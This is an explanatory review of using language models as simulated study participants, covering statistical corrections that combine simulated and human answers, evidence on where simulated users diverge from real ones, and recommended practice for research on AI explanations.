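$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

When simulated answers are plentiful, only the second part matters. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones and the two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap between them is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the human answers. The simple correction is therefore less precise than using the human answers alone when the correlation is below 0.5.

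*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde{f}} - \bar{f})$$

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and 0 gives the human mean. For the staff with attributions, a weight of 0.5 gives 74 + 0.5 × (82 − 81) = 74.5 percent. With the best weight and plentiful simulated answers, the estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human mean, so *n* people give as precise an estimate as *n* / (1 − ρ²) people would without simulated answers.

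| Correlation | 100 people are worth, simple correction | 100 people are worth, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

The relevant correlation is between each person's answer and the simulated answer for that person, within one condition. It is easy to confuse with the correlation Kenny and colleagues measured, which is between the average results of different conditions. That correlation can be high even if a language model can't predict how participants differ from one another.

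The figures in the table also apply only when there are far more simulated answers than human ones. At a correlation of 0.7, adding 100 extra simulated answers to a study of 100 people makes the estimate as precise as one from 132 people. Adding 1,000 makes it as precise as one from 180.

In small studies, the weight is uncertain. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with bell-shaped data, the weighted correction is more accurate than the human mean only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.10 with 100 people but 0.33 with 11, the number of doctors per group in the earlier example. Using the same people to choose the weight and estimate the mean also tends to make intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample prevents this but raises the threshold to 0.14 with 100 people.

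The gains so far have been small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) developed the idea of treating simulated answers as extra, less reliable observations. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for estimating a mean, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers. Another team, using 100 human responses to each of two surveys, gained up to 14 percent.

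A gain of 13 percent would reduce the group size in the earlier costing from 125 people to about 111, saving about £380 of the £3,375 in pay for one task. Better language models may raise the correlation, but only so far, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Scores in explanation studies may be especially hard to predict. Everyone in Baer and colleagues' experiment had a degree, yet their scores varied widely, so a profile listing age and education would probably not predict who works out how to use a heatmap.

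### Where simulated people fail

*Lost in Simulation* compared simulated and real customers of an AI agent that handles orders and returns for an online shop. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o also simulating the customer, then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's successes ranged from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of these tasks. Most groups had about 40 people.

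American participants succeeded on 31 percent of the tasks that the simulated customer had always failed, and on 39 percent of those where it had succeeded three times in five. Chance explains some of the first difference, because a task that failed five times might have succeeded on a sixth run. It doesn't explain why the simulation fitted some groups better than others:

| Group | Success with real users | Average gap from simulated success (points) |
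|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than the real ones. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and found the agent alone at fault in 49 percent of the simulated ones but only 24 percent of the real ones, where users made most of the mistakes. A designer who relied on the simulation would spend too much time fixing the agent and too little making the task clearer. The study covers one agent and one kind of shop, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

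In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce an experiment closer to explanation research. In the original experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The 90 questions covered five subjects and the openings expressed three levels of certainty, which gives 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of subject and certainty level.

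Wang and Hu put the same questions to language models with downloadable weights. The table shows the average error for the closest model and the largest model. It also gives a calculation of how far the results of a repeat with 50 new people would typically be from the original results.

| | Error in reliance rates (points) | Error in differences between subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 |
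| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Repeat with people | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Assuming that the subject area makes no difference would give an error of 4.6 points in the last column, lower than either model's. When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 90 percent of the time for mathematics and 83 percent for law. Qwen's corresponding figures were 55 and 2 percent.

Yet Qwen ranked the 15 rates much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. A rule based on the wording alone would score 0.94, so most of that agreement requires only knowing that people trust confident wording. A high rank correlation can therefore hide large errors in the effect a researcher wants to study. Wang and Hu had to guess which opening went with which question, and they didn't test the leading commercial models.

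*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested recent models as simulated users, using 1,777 real conversations in which an AI assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back after 27.1 percent of each. It pushed back mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the simulated user.

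On a subset of 200 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43 percent of challenges and 24 percent of endorsements. It reacted to disagreement, as people do, but pushed back about twice as often as they did. Researchers therefore need to check each language model separately, and to check how its behaviour changes between conditions as well as its average behaviour. Luna's behaviour would be a particular problem in a study of whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, because a participant who already knows the answer will catch them whatever the explanation.

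### Changing the condition can change the participant

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated participant's background can change with the experimental group, unlike a real person's age or education. A language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, using everything in the prompt, including the experimental condition. In their example, two AI health coaches talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and someone less active with the other coach. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coaches or from the model playing a different man.

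The lender's study could go wrong in the same way. A prompt full of SHAP values may lead the model to simulate someone who knows statistics, while the control prompt leads it to simulate an ordinary clerk. The apparent gain from the explanation would then include the difference between these two simulated people.

Lin and colleagues' check is to ask about traits that the condition can't change and compare the answers:

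$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z \mid \text{explanation}) - P(z \mid \text{control})|$$

If 60 percent of simulated staff in the explanation condition say they have studied statistics, compared with 35 percent in the control, the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Chance alone produces some distance, so the lender should also compare two separate runs of the control to see how much.

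The test covered six language models in three experiments. In one, a leading statement came before a political survey question, and in the other two, an agent praised or criticized a book or film. The simulated users' traits shifted between conditions in all three experiments, though only very slightly for two of the models in the film experiment. Some of these shifts are ambiguous because a leading statement could also change how real people describe their politics, so race and citizenship are cleaner checks.

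A partial remedy is to ask the simulated participants for more details in both conditions, pick one set of answers at random, and write it into the prompts for both. This usually reduced the shift when the details related to the topic, but general details such as income and education sometimes increased it. One model barely improved in the book and film experiments. The lender's prompts should at least fix how much each simulated employee knows about statistics and credit scoring.

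### The case for simulation

Many defenders of simulation don't propose to replace human participants. An article from Stanford (2025), for example, suggests using language models to test assumptions, run pilots and estimate sample sizes.

Hullman and colleagues report some encouraging results. Two large comparisons, together covering 226 experiments, found correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between simulated and human effect sizes. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A similar project reached 88 percent on economic experiments. Detailed information about individuals would also make the statistical correction worthwhile, although interviews add to the cost.

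Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three foreign-policy experiments, one of which tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. They gave GPT-4o profiles of the original participants. When participants decided alone, the simulation matched the human result in all three experiments. When they decided in groups, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues conclude that simulation can help researchers choose which treatments to test on people.

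Five out of six is modest evidence, since guessing would do at least as well 11 percent of the time, and GPT-4o may have learned about the original study, published in 2022, during training. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that predicted 10 of 12 directions correctly, and the two it missed were among the smaller effects. As in Kenny and colleagues' results, small gaps are the hardest to predict, so simulation is better for ruling out poor methods than for choosing the best one.

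Estimating sample sizes is the weakest of the proposed uses, because simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones. If simulated scores had half the real spread, researchers who used them to plan a study would recruit only a quarter of the people they needed. In *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a blog post about the work with Broska, Jessica Hullman suggests a safer approach, in which researchers have a language model generate data under different assumptions about the effect and the spread, then check whether their planned analysis would still work.

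### Which decisions need people

| Decision | What simulation can contribute | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design broken? | Finding leaked answers, missing information and scoring errors | Finding out how people misread the instructions |
| Which methods should we drop? | Removing those that do much worse with several language models | Testing one or two of the rejected methods as a check |
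| How many people do we need? | Trying out the analysis on invented data | Measuring the spread of scores in a pilot |
| How useful is this explanation? | Narrowing the margin of error through calibration | Answers in every condition |
| Does faithfulness predict usefulness? | Suggesting which methods to compare | Usefulness scores for every method compared |

A lender with eight candidate methods could proceed as follows:

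1. Write down in advance how large a simulated gap would justify dropping a method.
2. Run the study on at least two language models, including an explanation known to help and the check for changed participants.
3. Fix the faults this reveals and drop only the methods that fall below the limit with every language model.
4. Pilot the remaining conditions on people, and simulate each participant in the condition they saw.
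5. Calculate the correlation between human and simulated scores in each condition. Below about 0.3, the correction is unlikely to be worth the trouble.
6. Fix the language model, prompts and analysis, then run the main study with people in every condition.

For studies that use the correction, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) presents software that uses pilot data to divide a budget between people and simulation. In its example, a person costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. With $5,000, the software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which gives a standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people alone. Even though the example uses artificial data in which predictions follow human answers closely, 97 percent of the money goes to people under the recommended design.

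Researchers should publish the language model's version, the full prompts, the source of the profiles, the number of runs and every simulation they tried, including those they discarded. They should also state whether the study's materials could have been in the training data. If they used the correction, readers also need the human-only estimate and the correlation in each condition. For methods that were also tested in the human study, researchers should present the simulated and human results side by side. Hullman and colleagues note that if laboratories did this routinely, others could learn how far to trust a simulated ranking in each field.
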